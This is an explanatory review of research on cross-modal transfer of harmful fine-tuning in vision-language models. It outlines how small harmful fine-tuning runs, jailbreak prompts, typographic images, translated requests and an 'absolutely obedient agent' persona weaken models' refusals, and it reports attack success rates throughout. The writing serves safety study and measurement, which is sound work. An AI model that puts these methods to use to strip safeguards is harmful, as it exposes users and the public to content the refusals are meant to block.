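# Cross-modal transfer of harmful fine-tuning in multimodal models

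## How multimodal models are built and where their refusals come from

A multimodal model takes in images or speech as well as text. Its developer trains it to refuse dangerous requests, and other organisations often train it further on their own examples, which is called fine-tuning. Fine-tuning can weaken refusals, sometimes unintentionally. Cross-modal transfer occurs when training on one kind of input changes the model's behaviour on another.

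A vision-language model reads images and text and answers in text. Suppose an insurer fine-tunes one on photographs of damaged cars, and a user then types a request for instructions to make a poison, with no picture attached. The original model would have refused. Whether the fine-tuned model still refuses depends first on which parts of the model the fine-tuning changed and whether a typed request passes through those parts.

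### From a picture to an answer

In *Visual Instruction Tuning*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) built LLaVA, an open vision-language model that researchers still use for experiments, from an encoder, a connector and a backbone. The encoder, a ready-made image model called CLIP, turns the picture into numerical vectors, Z. The connector is a single matrix, W, which multiplies Z to produce H = WZ, vectors of the same length as the vectors that represent words. The backbone, a language model called Vicuna, receives the picture and word vectors in one sequence and writes the answer piece by piece.

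Text does not pass through the encoder or connector. The backbone looks up a vector for each word or piece of a word and processes these vectors directly. So if fine-tuning changes only the encoder or connector, the model's answer to a request without a picture cannot change. Text-only fine-tuning also leaves the encoder and connector unchanged, because no training signal reaches them. In a model of this type, any transfer between images and text has to go through the backbone's weights.

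Developers choose which parts of a multimodal model to train and which to freeze, or leave unchanged. Liu and colleagues first trained only LLaVA's connector, using 595,000 pictures with captions. In the second stage, visual instruction tuning, they kept the encoder frozen and trained the connector and the whole backbone on 158,000 examples of questions and instructions about images. This second stage puts refusals at risk because it changes the weights that produce them. *LoopVL* (2026) describes a more recent model whose training also begins with the encoder and backbone frozen and only the interface between them being trained.

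Many developers have since stopped joining finished parts. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) describes a shift towards models that learn from images from the start of training. These are usually called natively multimodal, though usage varies. *More Than Seeing* (2026) reserves the term for models trained from scratch on mixed images and text, with a training objective that covers only the text. The survey *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (An, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses a broader definition that includes models with a separate encoder, such as Qwen3-VL. Models in this broader group freeze parts on a schedule. In Qwen2-VL, the encoder trains first while the backbone stays frozen, then both train, and then the encoder is frozen for chat training. Chameleon instead trains every module together from the first step. Recent models also differ in whether they start with a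 finished encoder. According to *Youtu-VL 2.0* (2026), the developers of Kimi K3 trained its image encoder from scratch, whereas Youtu-VL 2.0 starts from a finished encoder and trains on text and images throughout its early training.

LLaVA's backbone had finished its training as a chat model before it processed any images, so visual instruction tuning could overwrite whatever refusals it had. A native model is trained on images before it gets its refusal training. Most of what happens to LLaVA under image training may therefore be a poor guide to what happens when someone fine-tunes a native model, and a result from one design needs to be tested again in the other.

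### Refusals learned mostly from text

A language model learns to refuse from examples of good answers and from human or automated ratings of its own answers. Zong, Bohdal and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost*, point out that the backbone has usually had this training before developers join it to an encoder. The models they studied were then trained on captions and questions about pictures, with no dedicated safety data. The researchers built what they believed to be the first training set for image-grounded safety, meaning appropriate refusal or caution when the request includes an image. It had 2,000 images and about 3,000 instruction-and-answer pairs, compared with LLaVA's 158,000.

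Larger collections came later, including SPA-VL and Safe RLHF-V, both listed by An and colleagues. They pair requests containing images with preferred and rejected answers. The claim that refusals come from text therefore describes the LLaVA generation fairly well, but current models less accurately.

### What fine-tuning changes

Fine-tuning adjusts the model's weights so that the answers in the new examples become more probable. In the notation of Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, it looks for the change Δθ to the weights θ that minimises

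$$-\sum_i \log p(a_i \mid s_i, u_i;\ \theta + \Delta\theta),$$

where s is the standing instruction to the model, u the user's message and a the desired answer. No term in this sum rewards the model for keeping its old refusals. They survive only so far as the new examples happen to leave them alone.

Full fine-tuning updates every weight. LoRA, which needs fewer computing resources, keeps each original weight matrix fixed and adds the product of two thin trainable matrices to it. The width of the thin matrices, called the rank, sets how much the model can change. For a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, LoRA trains about 65,000 numbers at rank 8 and about a million at rank 128, compared with 16.8 million in full fine-tuning. LoRA runs can differ in which parts of the model they train. *OnceSelect* (2026) describes a typical LLaVA run that adds LoRA matrices to the backbone, freezes the encoder and trains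 all the connector's weights. Gulati and Raval (2026), in *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, instead add LoRA matrices to both the vision and language components.

Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that fine-tuning on a small amount of harmful text can undo many of a chat model's refusals. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat, then tested them on 330 harmful instructions that were not in the training data. GPT-4 graded each answer from 1 to 5 for harm, and the harmfulness rate was the share of answers that scored 5. Fine-tuning on ten harmful examples raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate from 1.8% to 88.8% and cost less than 20 cents. The same ten examples raised Llama-2's rate from 0.3% to 50.0%, and fifty examples raised it to 80.3%.

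Fine-tuning on harmless data also raised the rate of harmful answers, though by less. After one pass through Alpaca, a widely used set of everyday instructions, the rate rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2. Qi and colleagues also wrote ten examples with no toxic content that taught the model to call itself an absolutely obedient agent, and these raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate to 87.3%. So a content filter may distinguish harmful fine-tuning (on examples of harmful answers) from benign fine-tuning (on examples with no harmful content), but it can't ensure that the resulting model is safe. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally did more harm on the same Alpaca data, so comparisons of image training with text training need to keep those settings the same.

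Newer language models are still vulnerable to tampering. In *TAMPERBENCH*, Hossain, Tseng and colleagues (2026) attacked 21 open-weight language models, mostly by fine-tuning them but also by interfering directly with their internal activations. Five of the models had added defences against this kind of tampering. The researchers searched over training settings for each attack and discarded any result that lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test by more than a tenth. In these text-only tests, at least one attack on each model produced a harmfulness score above 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1.

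### Four kinds of request

Whether a vision-language model still refuses a harmful request, such as one for help forging a prescription, can depend on the form the request takes.

- **Harmful text alone:** the user types the request and attaches nothing.
- **Harmful text with a harmless image:** the user types the same request and attaches, say, a photo of a beach.
- **Harmful image with neutral text:** the user attaches a photo of a prescription pad beside a half-finished forgery and asks for the next step.
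- **Typographic image:** the request itself appears as writing inside the picture, and the typed text only asks the model to follow it.

A harmful request typed without a picture is closest to what refusal training covered. When a picture of a half-finished forgery comes with innocent text, the model has to detect the danger from the image encoder's output. A typographic image keeps the dangerous words but sends them through the encoder, so the model must read them before it can refuse. Misreading an image can therefore cause a model to fail to refuse or to fail to answer.

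Attaching an unrelated image to a request can change whether a model refuses it. *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 open models in 22 configurations on harmful and harmless typed requests, with and without a plain white image. The image clearly shifted the readiness to refuse in 17 configurations, making ten stricter and seven looser. A version of LLaVA that Zong and colleagues had retrained without the harmful examples they found in its data refused 61.8% of harmful requests as plain text and 29.3% with the image attached. Qwen3-VL-2B went from refusing 40.0% of harmless requests to refusing 74.1%. No fine-tuning took place between the two measurements, so a gap between text and image scores after fine-tuning is weak evidence of the fine-tuning's effect unless the gap was absent before.

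The effect of typographic images has also varied between studies. *MM-SafetyBench* (2023) reports that they raised the attack success rate on LLaVA-1.5-7B by more than 30% on average compared with questions without an image. *MMJailBench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite on average across 16 newer models. Requests in images succeeded 40.59% of the time, compared with 50.70% for the same requests as text, though results differed widely between models.

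### What the scores count

Papers in this literature often report an attack success rate and a refusal rate. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that the model answers instead of refusing. The refusal rate is the share of requests that it refuses. On harmful requests, the two should add up to 100% if one judge classifies every response as either an answer or a refusal, but often no judge does this. A high refusal rate on harmless requests is a fault.

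An attack's measured success rate depends heavily on how the judge recognises success. Zong and colleagues counted an attack as successful when the answer contained none of a list of stock refusal phrases, a test that is easy to run but also easy to fool. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tried an attack that translates the request into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. Its success rate was 96.0% by phrase matching, but 2.7% when a model graded the answers for specific and convincing content. They read 50 of the answers from one model and found that 31 had only translated the request back into English. The number of attempts matters just as much. If attempts are independent and each has probability p of working, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K, so a 1% chance per attempt becomes about 60% over 90 attempts.

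The judged misalignment score measures how badly a fine-tuned model answers ordinary questions unrelated to its training subject. Gulati and Raval used it to look for emergent misalignment, broad bad behaviour that appears after training on harmful examples from one narrow subject, and they found it. They drew three answers to each question, some with pictures and some without, and a judging model scored the answers from 0 to 100. They then kept the worst answer to each question and averaged the scores over the questions. An average of 40 could mean that two in five of these answers were appalling, or that all of them were moderately bad. It does not mean that the model complied with 40% of harmful requests, because the questions did not include any.

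Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that attack success rates can be compared only if the underlying quantities are worth comparing and each rate measures its own quantity well. An attack success rate from one study and a misalignment score from another fail the first condition. A trustworthy comparison is narrow, using the same requests, judge and number of attempts before and after fine-tuning.

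### Training data against test data

Experiments on transfer fit into a grid, with the fine-tuning data down the side and the test requests along the top.

| Fine-tuning data | Test: text alone | Test: request with an image |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | Same modality. The 2023 finding belongs here. | Cross-modal. Only the backbone has changed. |
| Images with questions and answers | Cross-modal. Only changes to the backbone can show. | Same modality. Changes to any part can show. |

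Speech adds another row and column in the same way. The damage that visual instruction tuning does to refusals of typed requests belongs in the lower left cell, and Qi and colleagues had already done one run of this kind in 2023.

Comparing scores down a column is safer than comparing them along a row. Each column uses the same test on models with different training, so a difference in scores reflects the training if the researchers matched its amount and settings. The tests differ along a row, and the white picture of Zhang and colleagues shows how much a test alone can shift a score.

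Image fine-tuning always includes text, which the row labels don't show. Each LLaVA training example is a picture with written questions and answers, and the training objective covers only the answers. Liu and colleagues had a text-only version of GPT-4 write those questions and answers from captions and lists of object positions. In Gulati and Raval's harmful set, the pictures are ordinary photographs of faces, and the racism is in the questions and answers. If a model fine-tuned on such data starts to comply with dangerous typed requests, the pictures may have contributed nothing. Separating the effect of the pictures from that of the text requires a second fine-tuning run on the same questions and answers, with the images removed or replaced by blanks.

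## Three views on whether safety is shared across modalities

In a model built like LLaVA, fine-tuning on one modality can change behaviour on another only through the shared backbone. Researchers make different assumptions about how much transfers. If the backbone handles refusals the same way for all inputs, harmful fine-tuning on images should also weaken refusals of text requests. If it processes images and text separately, most of the damage should be limited to requests with images. A third possibility is that the amount of transfer may depend on how the developer connected the image encoder to the backbone.

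### One backbone, one set of refusals

Chakraborty, Shayegani and colleagues (2024) argue in *Cross-Modal Safety Alignment* that whatever combination of inputs a model accepts, "all inputs are ultimately fused into the language space", and the backbone writes every answer. They used this premise to justify removing harmful behaviour with text data alone, which would spare developers from collecting harmful examples for each new modality. By the same reasoning, damage to the backbone should affect the model's answers to every type of input.

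Some studies of these models' internals also suggest that safety is shared across modalities. *SafeNexus* (2026) describes a compact set of safety neurons common to all modalities. D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026) found in *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* that a refusal signal extracted from text can also increase refusals of unsafe images. But *Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models* (2026) reports only partial overlap, with some risks tied to one modality.

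Languages offer a useful comparison because they also enter one backbone in different forms. In *Towards Understanding the Fragility of Multilingual LLMs against Fine-Tuning Attacks*, Poppi, Yong and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned two chat models on 100 harmful question-and-answer pairs in a single language. They sent the models harmful requests in nine languages and counted a violation only when two automatic judges both called the answer harmful. Training Qwen-2-7B in English raised its violation rate from 0.0% to 50.8% in English, 0.0% to 48.6% in Chinese, 3.4% to 42.5% in Arabic and 9.0% to 40.0% in Bengali. The models could still answer ordinary questions in several languages, so the training had not simply broken them.

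Poppi and colleagues then looked for the weights responsible. They scored each weight by multiplying its change during fine-tuning by the gradient of the loss on harmful examples in a given language, and kept the top fifth. In the English-trained Qwen-2, the top fifths for English and Bengali shared 67.7% of their weights, compared with 36.2% for harmful and harmless English examples and 20% for two random fifths. Copying only the weights common to the languages into the original model reproduced much of the damage, with violation rates of 31.7% in English and 29.8% in Bengali. Freezing those weights before fine-tuning did not prevent the damage, because changes to other weights had a similar effect. Damage can therefore spread widely even when no single set of weights is responsible for refusals.

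*Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) offers a simpler account, in which the languages share a refusal direction. This is a direction in the model's internal activations along which refused and answered requests differ. In a study of 14 languages, using a direction computed from English bypassed refusals in the others almost every time.

The comparison with images is weaker because a multilingual model learns its languages through the same table of word vectors, mostly before its refusal training, whereas LLaVA's backbone received images only after that training. Natively multimodal models are closer to the language case, so they should show more transfer than LLaVA if the analogy is sound. Poppi and colleagues left multimodal models for future work.

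Fine-tuning on harmless data also gives less consistent results than fine-tuning on harmful data. Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, trained six small models on 1,000 harmless examples in each of nine languages. Llama-3.2-3B answered more harmful requests in English afterwards, whatever the training language, but only the versions trained in Hindi, English, Portuguese and Spanish answered more in their training language. After training in a language other than English, Gemma-3-4B generally answered fewer harmful requests in English and many more in the training language. The insurer's photographs of damaged cars are harmless data, so its case is closer to these mixed results than to the uniform damage that Poppi and colleagues found.

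### Images outside the reach of text training

Text safety training prepares the backbone for the activations that words produce, but a picture with the same dangerous meaning can produce very different ones. *VLM-Guard* (2025) argues that a language model clearly distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones, and that adding images blurs this distinction because of the modality gap, a separation of image and text inside the space they are meant to share.

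Xu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Modal Safety Mechanism Transfer in Large Vision-Language Models*, tested this with 20,531 images of guns, knives, blood, pornography and similar subjects. They had a model caption each image, then asked vision-language models to describe the toxic content of either the picture or the caption. Qwen-VL-Chat avoided a toxic answer for 86.9% of the gun captions, almost the same as its backbone language model alone (86.4%), but for only 5.7% of the gun pictures. The model still refused text after learning to handle images, but those refusals hardly applied to pictures. The 5.7% isn't alarming in itself, since many developers would want a model to describe a photograph of a gun. But that doesn't explain the gap, because the captions came with the same instruction.

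Xu and colleagues traced the gap to the backbone layers where refusals begin, in which an image's activations differ too much from its caption's. *Self-Aware Safety Augmentation* (2025) attributes the problem to the model merging image and text meanings only after the layers that matter most for safety.

Newer models often refuse harmful pictures. In *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave ten of these models harmful images with a fixed, neutral request to list the steps of the activity shown. Refusal rates ranged from 10.4% for GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking to 93.4% for Qwen3.5-9B. All ten models refused more often when the harmful request was written in the image, which is consistent with models refusing mainly in response to words, including words in pictures. The high refusal rates don't show that safety training on text carries over to images, since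 developers may have trained these models on harmful images as well.

These experiments concern protection, so predicting damage from them requires a further inference. If images and text occupy different regions, fine-tuning on images should mostly change how the backbone handles images, and the model should still refuse most of the typed requests it refused before.

### The join between the parts

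The best case for the view that no general answer exists comes from differences in model design. Some developers keep picture vectors out of the word sequence and add attention layers to the backbone that draw on the picture, with gates that control how much it contributes. According to *NVLM* (2024), they can then freeze the original language model during visual instruction tuning, which "ensures no degradation in text performance". In the more common design, where picture vectors join the word sequence, freezing the backbone led to poor results on vision tasks, which *NVLM* attributes to the connector's limited capacity. Developers of the two designs therefore have different reasons to train the backbone, and the same image data could leave text refusals untouched in one model and weaken them in another.

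Larger language models have weakened that contrast. In *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) trained a connector of 50 million parameters between a frozen image encoder and GLM-5.2, a frozen language model with 743 billion parameters. The combined model scored 56.8% on MMMU-Pro, a difficult test of questions about images, compared with 42.3% without the images. Training only the connector on another 1,000 examples raised its accuracy at matching points between pictures from 26.2% to 56.4%. Because the language model stays frozen, an insurer that fine-tuned a model this way could not weaken its refusals of typed requests. However, GLM-5.2 gained little from images when a question required comparing several of them, and *NVLM* reports better results on images from training the language model too, with text-only data mixed in.

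The three views are the same for models with a frozen backbone but differ for models whose backbone changes. Xu and colleagues provide some evidence that design matters in those models. They trained a model to produce similar activations for an image and its caption. Without any refusal training on images, it avoided toxic answers for 30.8% of gun pictures, compared with 2.0% for LLaVA-1.6 with the same backbone. D'Incà and colleagues likewise found that their text-derived signal worked better on images after they corrected for the mismatch between text and images.

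Li and colleagues found evidence for the other side. In both adapted and natively multimodal models, they traced text safety to a small number of neurons but could not do the same for image safety. How they classify the models is debatable, since they class Qwen3-VL as adapted while An and colleagues class it as native in their survey. More importantly, their result is about where refusals come from, and two models could be alike in that respect but still respond differently to harmful fine-tuning.

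### What each view predicts

| Fine-tuning data and test | Shared backbone | Separate regions | Design decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text, tested on text | Refusals weaken | Refusals weaken | Refusals weaken |
| Text, tested on images | Refusals weaken about as much as on text | Refusals of harmful pictures mostly survive | Depends on how closely images resemble text in the layers that changed |
| Images, tested on text | Refusals weaken about as much as on images | Refusals mostly survive | No change with a frozen backbone; otherwise depends on the model |
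| Images, tested on images | Refusals weaken | Refusals weaken | Refusals weaken, though the amount depends on which parts train |

The predictions assume training that is harmful enough to weaken refusals in its own modality. They differ only when the training and test modalities differ, and even those tests are imperfect. For example, a model fine-tuned only on text might agree to a dangerous typed request with a photo of a beach attached. The danger is in the words, so this could happen even if the model's refusals for pictures were entirely separate. A harmful picture with neutral text is a better test.

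In the opposite direction, the comparison run with blank images matters most to supporters of a shared mechanism. Without it, they would count the effect of the written questions and answers as evidence that the images caused the damage. Speech allows a better-controlled comparison because researchers can present the same words typed or spoken.

### Protection and damage

People in this debate often conflate two claims. The first, shared protection, is that refusals learned on text also cover images. The second, shared damage, is that harmful training in one modality weakens refusals in the other. Xu and colleagues found that a model refused captions but not pictures, which is a failure of shared protection but leaves open whether damage is shared.

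Harmful training can spread between languages even when refusal training carries over poorly. Poppi and colleagues cite earlier work in which refusal training in English transferred poorly to other languages, even Mandarin Chinese, and in which translating a harmful request often got past a model's refusals. Yet in their own experiments, harmful training in one language spread to all the others they tested.

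Damage from harmful fine-tuning can spread between text and images even when text refusals don't cover harmful images, because it only requires that the two depend on some of the same weights. Text refusals cover a harmful image only if it produces activations similar enough to those of a harmful sentence.

Shukor and Cord (2024), in *Implicit Multimodal Alignment*, found this combination when they put images, video, audio and text through frozen language models. Vectors from different modalities stayed in different narrow regions, but the inputs relied on many of the same weights. The researchers selected the most important weights for each dataset, then measured the overlap between two datasets as the number of weights selected for both divided by the number selected for either. The overlap was 0.65 between a set of questions about images and a set of text captions, and 0.69 between two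 sets of questions about images.

Some of that overlap would occur anyway. Two random selections would score about 0.33 if each kept half the weights and 0.54 if each kept 70%, the two levels that Shukor and Cord used. Their measure of importance also includes the size of each weight, which is the same for every input. They studied tasks such as captioning, so the weights that matter for refusals could overlap more or less.

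The reverse combination is also possible. A model could start out refusing harmful requests equally well in text and images, then learn from harmful image examples to comply only when a picture is present. It would still refuse harmful text-only requests, even though the original protection was shared.

### A one-layer illustration

An invented example with a single layer shows how partial sharing can produce conflicting results. The layer multiplies an input vector by a matrix W, and a fixed formula, linear in the layer's output, turns that output into a refusal score. The model refuses when the score is above 0. Let A be a harmful request in the modality used for training and B a harmful request in the other. A training step on A changes the layer by

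$$\Delta W = -\eta\, g\, A^{\top},$$

where η is the step size and g is the gradient of the training loss with respect to the layer's output. The effect of that change on B is

$$\Delta W\, B = -\eta\, g\, (A^{\top} B).$$

The last factor is the dot product of A and B. If both vectors have length 1, this equals their cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. B's score therefore changes by the change in A's score times the cosine. Further steps on A have the same form, so the ratio between the two changes stays the same however long training lasts.

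Both scores start at 2. The weaker training run lowers A's score by 3, to −1, and the stronger run lowers it by 6, to −4. The model now answers A in both cases.

| Cosine similarity of A and B | B's score after weaker training | B's score after stronger training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | −0.7 (answers) | −3.4 (answers) |
| 0.5 | 0.5 (refuses) | −1.0 (answers) |
| 0.1 | 1.7 (refuses) | 1.4 (refuses) |

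At a cosine of 0.5, the weaker training would produce no transfer and the stronger training would produce complete transfer, even in the same layer. At 0.1, A's score would have to fall by more than 20 before the model answered B, and by then the training might well have ruined the model in other ways. The shared-backbone view in effect assumes high similarity and the separate-regions view assumes low similarity, while on the third view similarity depends on the developer's design.

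Lee and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the average image vector and the average text vector at each layer of GLM-5.2. It was 0.02 at the input, 0.46 by layer 12 and 0.91 at layer 77, the last. If the one-layer example carried over, changes to early layers would hardly transfer, while changes to late layers would transfer almost completely. Two LoRA runs on the same data could then show different amounts of transfer because they trained different layers.

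There are good reasons to be cautious about carrying it over. An average hides differences between individual vectors, and in GLM-5.2 the image and text vectors remained largely separable even at the last layer. A real backbone also has attention and other nonlinear steps between its layers. The most important similarity may be at the position just before the answer, where Li and colleagues and D'Incà and colleagues both looked for signs of refusal. Every request ends with the same kind of marker, with or without a picture, so the activations there may be more alike than those of the picture and the words themselves.

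### A transfer ratio

A transfer ratio describes how far an effect spreads. It is the change on the untrained modality divided by the change on the trained one:

$$T = \frac{\text{attack success on B after training} - \text{attack success on B before}}{\text{attack success on A after training} - \text{attack success on A before}}$$

A ratio of 0 means the untrained modality did not change, and 1 means both changed by the same number of percentage points. For the English-trained Qwen-2, the ratio is 0.96 for Chinese (48.6 ÷ 50.8) and 0.61 for Bengali (31.0 ÷ 50.8).

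Xu and colleagues' safety transfer rate has a similar name but measures shared protection. It divides a vision-language model's rate of safe responses to toxic images by its backbone's rate on toxic text. For Qwen-VL-Chat and guns, the result is about 0.07. This ratio does not show how harmful fine-tuning would affect the model.

The transfer ratio is misleading when one modality has little room to change. Qwen-VL-Chat already failed on about 94% of the gun pictures. Suppose harmful text training raised its failure rate on gun captions by 80 percentage points and also made it fail on every gun picture. The ratio would still be only about 0.07. A researcher might conclude that the training had barely affected image safety, even though the model no longer refused any gun pictures.

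Using different test prompts for text and images can make the ratio too high. In experiments by Chakraborty and colleagues, the original LLaVA-1.5 gave harmful answers to 16.2% of typed test requests and 75.7% of requests from a separate image-based attack. A perfect repair using text alone would reduce both rates to zero. The ratio would then be 4.7 because the image attack succeeded more often before the repair, even though the repair worked no better on images than on text.

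Even with matched prompts and plenty of room for change, the ratio can depend on the amount of training. In the one-layer example with a cosine of 0.5, B's score always changes half as much as A's, but the ratio based on refusal counts is 0 after the weaker run and 1 after the stronger. A test with many requests would smooth this jump into a curve, because some requests start closer to the threshold than others. One measurement would still give only one point on the curve, so an experiment needs to test at least two amounts of training.

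The ratio is also unreliable when the changes are small or opposite. If the rate in the trained modality barely changes, random variation in a few answers can make the ratio enormous. If one modality becomes stricter and the other looser, as in some of the runs by Hawkins and colleagues, the ratio is negative and hard to interpret. Dividing each modality's final rate by its starting rate doesn't help, because a low starting rate inflates the result. For example, Gemma-3-4B answered four times as many harmful Portuguese requests after training in Portuguese, but models in that study usually started from lower rates in other languages than in English.

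Attack success can also rise because a model has lost ability. Hossain and colleagues found that when they stopped limiting the loss of general ability, some attacks produced models that scored as harmful but might have been too damaged to give much practical help. Text-only fine-tuning could also make a model worse at recognising what an image shows, so that it answers a harmful request because it missed the danger. Testing the model on ordinary image questions before and after training would help distinguish this from a loss of refusals.

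## Does ordinary image training weaken refusals of text requests?

Researchers can compare a vision-language model built like LLaVA with the language model it was built from by giving both the same typed requests. Zong and colleagues tested pairs of models this way in 2024, without attaching images. In every pair, the vision-language model answered more of the harmful requests, even though the image training was not meant to teach anything harmful. The cause is harder to establish, because the "image training" data contains much more than images.

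### The same requests before and after

Zong and colleagues compared two sizes of LLaVA-1.5 with Vicuna, and another vision-language model, MiniGPT-v2, with Llama-2-7B-Chat. They used 500 harmful instructions from AdvBench, first as written and then with an added order to begin the answer with "Absolutely, here's". They also used XSTest, which has 200 harmful requests and 250 harmless ones that look dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process. The table gives the percentage of requests that each model answered, counting any response without a stock refusal phrase as an answer. The researchers retrained the "cleaned" models after removing harmful examples from the data.

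| Model | AdvBench | AdvBench with added order | XSTest, harmful | XSTest, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 3.28 | 69.42 | 9.5 | 74.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 6.45 | 78.27 | 26.5 | 91.2 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, LoRA | 10.62 | 82.31 | 31.0 | 88.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, cleaned | 5.77 | 73.27 | 22.5 | 83.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, LoRA, cleaned | 5.96 | 75.96 | 21.5 | 88.0 |
| Vicuna-13B | 0.38 | 49.81 | 5.5 | 75.2 |
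| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 2.12 | 74.23 | 10.0 | 85.2 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0.00 | 7.50 | 3.0 | 68.4 |
| MiniGPT-v2 (LoRA) | 19.04 | 22.50 | 16.5 | 88.8 |

The smaller LLaVA answered twice as many plain AdvBench requests after image training, but the increase was only from about 16 in 500 to about 32. The XSTest result is more worrying, because the model answered 53 of the 200 harmful requests, up from 19. MiniGPT-v2 changed most on AdvBench, where its base model had refused every request. Vicuna, by contrast, was not very safe even before image training. Its 7B version already answered most of the AdvBench requests when one sentence was added to the prompt.

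Some of these differences depend on the judge. Zong and colleagues also scored the answers with Llama-Guard, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe. With this judge, the rate of unsafe answers to harmful XSTest requests rose from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 11.0% for LLaVA-1.5-7B, but stayed at 1.0% for the fully fine-tuned 13B pair. The 13B pair's AdvBench rate rose only from 0.19% to 0.38%. The researchers relied mainly on phrase matching because Llama-Guard misses some harmful answers. For example, it labeled as safe a fake product review that the user had requested to manipulate sales. Still, the damage to the 7B model and MiniGPT-v2 appears with both judges, while the evidence of damage to plain refusals in the 13B model is thin.

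### A smaller test with jailbreak prompts

Pantazopoulos, Parekh and colleagues (2024), in *Learning To See But Forgetting To Follow*, made a similar comparison but read the answers themselves. They tested three vision-language models with different connectors: LLaVA-1.5-13B, Qwen-VL-Chat and InternLM-XComposer2. They put 40 questions about prohibited subjects to each model and its backbone, then repeated each question with each of four jailbreak prompts, which are texts designed to stop a model from refusing. The vision-language models received every request twice, once with a relevant picture and once with a plain white one. The researchers labelled the resulting 1,800 answers as refusals, neutral, harmful or not applicable.

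All three vision-language models gave harmful answers more often than their backbones. LLaVA gave 27.5% more than Vicuna with a jailbreak prompt and 6% more without one, the latter a difference of only two or three questions in 40. The annotators agreed moderately on a sample of 100 answers (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.674, where 1 is perfect agreement).

The white picture was a poor stand-in for having no picture, because Zhang and colleagues later found that it can shift refusals. Pantazopoulos and colleagues also saw more harmful answers with the white picture than with a relevant one when they used jailbreak prompts. Their result therefore combines the effect of the training with the effect of attaching an image, while Zong and colleagues measured only the effect of the training. The Pantazopoulos study is better evidence that the problem occurs across several designs than of how much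 image training changes a model's answers to text alone.

### Harmful examples in the training data

The simplest explanation is that the training data included text-only examples and unsafe content. LLaVA-1.5's instruction data has about 665,000 examples, including conversations from ShareGPT, a collection of users' chats with ChatGPT. MiniGPT-v2's data includes Unnatural Instructions, a set of text instructions written by a language model. Zong and colleagues found unsafe entries in both models' training data.

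Llama-Guard flagged 247 of LLaVA's training examples. Three of the five harmful examples the researchers print show no image: a sexual role-play, an article insulting people who celebrate Christmas, and a song in Serbian about drugs. Training on such examples is harmful fine-tuning on text, though heavily diluted. The flagged examples made up about one in 2,700 of LLaVA's training set, whereas Qi and colleagues trained on only ten examples, all of them harmful.

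In the fully fine-tuned 7B model, retraining without the flagged examples undid only about a fifth of the increase on AdvBench and a quarter of the increase on harmful XSTest requests. With LoRA, it undid about 63% and 44%. Llama-Guard's own scores, however, show the fully fine-tuned 7B model getting worse on AdvBench after the cleaning, from 6.92% to 9.42%, although it improved on XSTest. Cleaning may also have left harmful examples that Llama-Guard failed to recognise.

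The LoRA versions of LLaVA were less safe than the fully trained ones until the flagged examples were removed, even though LoRA updates fewer parameters. This is unexpected if, as *A Survey of Safety on Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) states, updating more parameters does more damage. Zong and colleagues suggest that LoRA learns more readily from a small amount of data, including the harmful part. Learning rates could also matter. In their later safety training of LLaVA, Zong and colleagues used a rate of 0.0002 for LoRA and 0.00001 for full fine-tuning, and Qi and colleagues found that higher rates generally did more harm. A fair comparison would have to control for learning rate before attributing any difference in safety to the number of parameters updated.

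In *How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested the harmful-examples explanation more strictly. Before training, they checked the questions and answers in LLaVA's data with a newer version of Llama-Guard and the images with a separate detector, and dropped any example that failed either check. They then trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on the remaining data, following the LLaVA-1.5 recipe.

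The attack success rate on typed requests rose from 10.4% to 54.4%, climbing as training went on. It rose from 6.5% to 26.2% on SorryBench, one of the two collections of requests, and from 10.9% to 58.1% on WildJailbreak, which is built from tactics that users had tried on chatbots. Harmful examples that the data filter missed are a less likely cause, because the same classifier judged the answers and would also miss most of the harmful answers those examples taught.

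The paper also reports an increase from 11.6% to 58.7% for Vicuna-7B. The 58.7% figure may be less reliable, because all four scores for the adapted Vicuna are identical to those listed for the released LLaVA-1.5-7B, which was trained on unfiltered data. The Llama-2 result doesn't have this problem.

So harmful examples can't be the whole explanation, but even this experiment doesn't isolate the effect of images. The training data probably still included the harmless text conversations, because the run's roughly 10,000 steps of 64 examples match the size of LLaVA-1.5's full mix, and the researchers grouped examples into batches by modality. A model could have lost refusals by training on those conversations or on the text in the image examples.

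### A habit of complying

Instruction data of this kind contains mostly helpful answers and hardly any refusals, so a model trained on it might learn to answer any request. On this account, the model can still recognise a harmful request but is more likely to comply than before.

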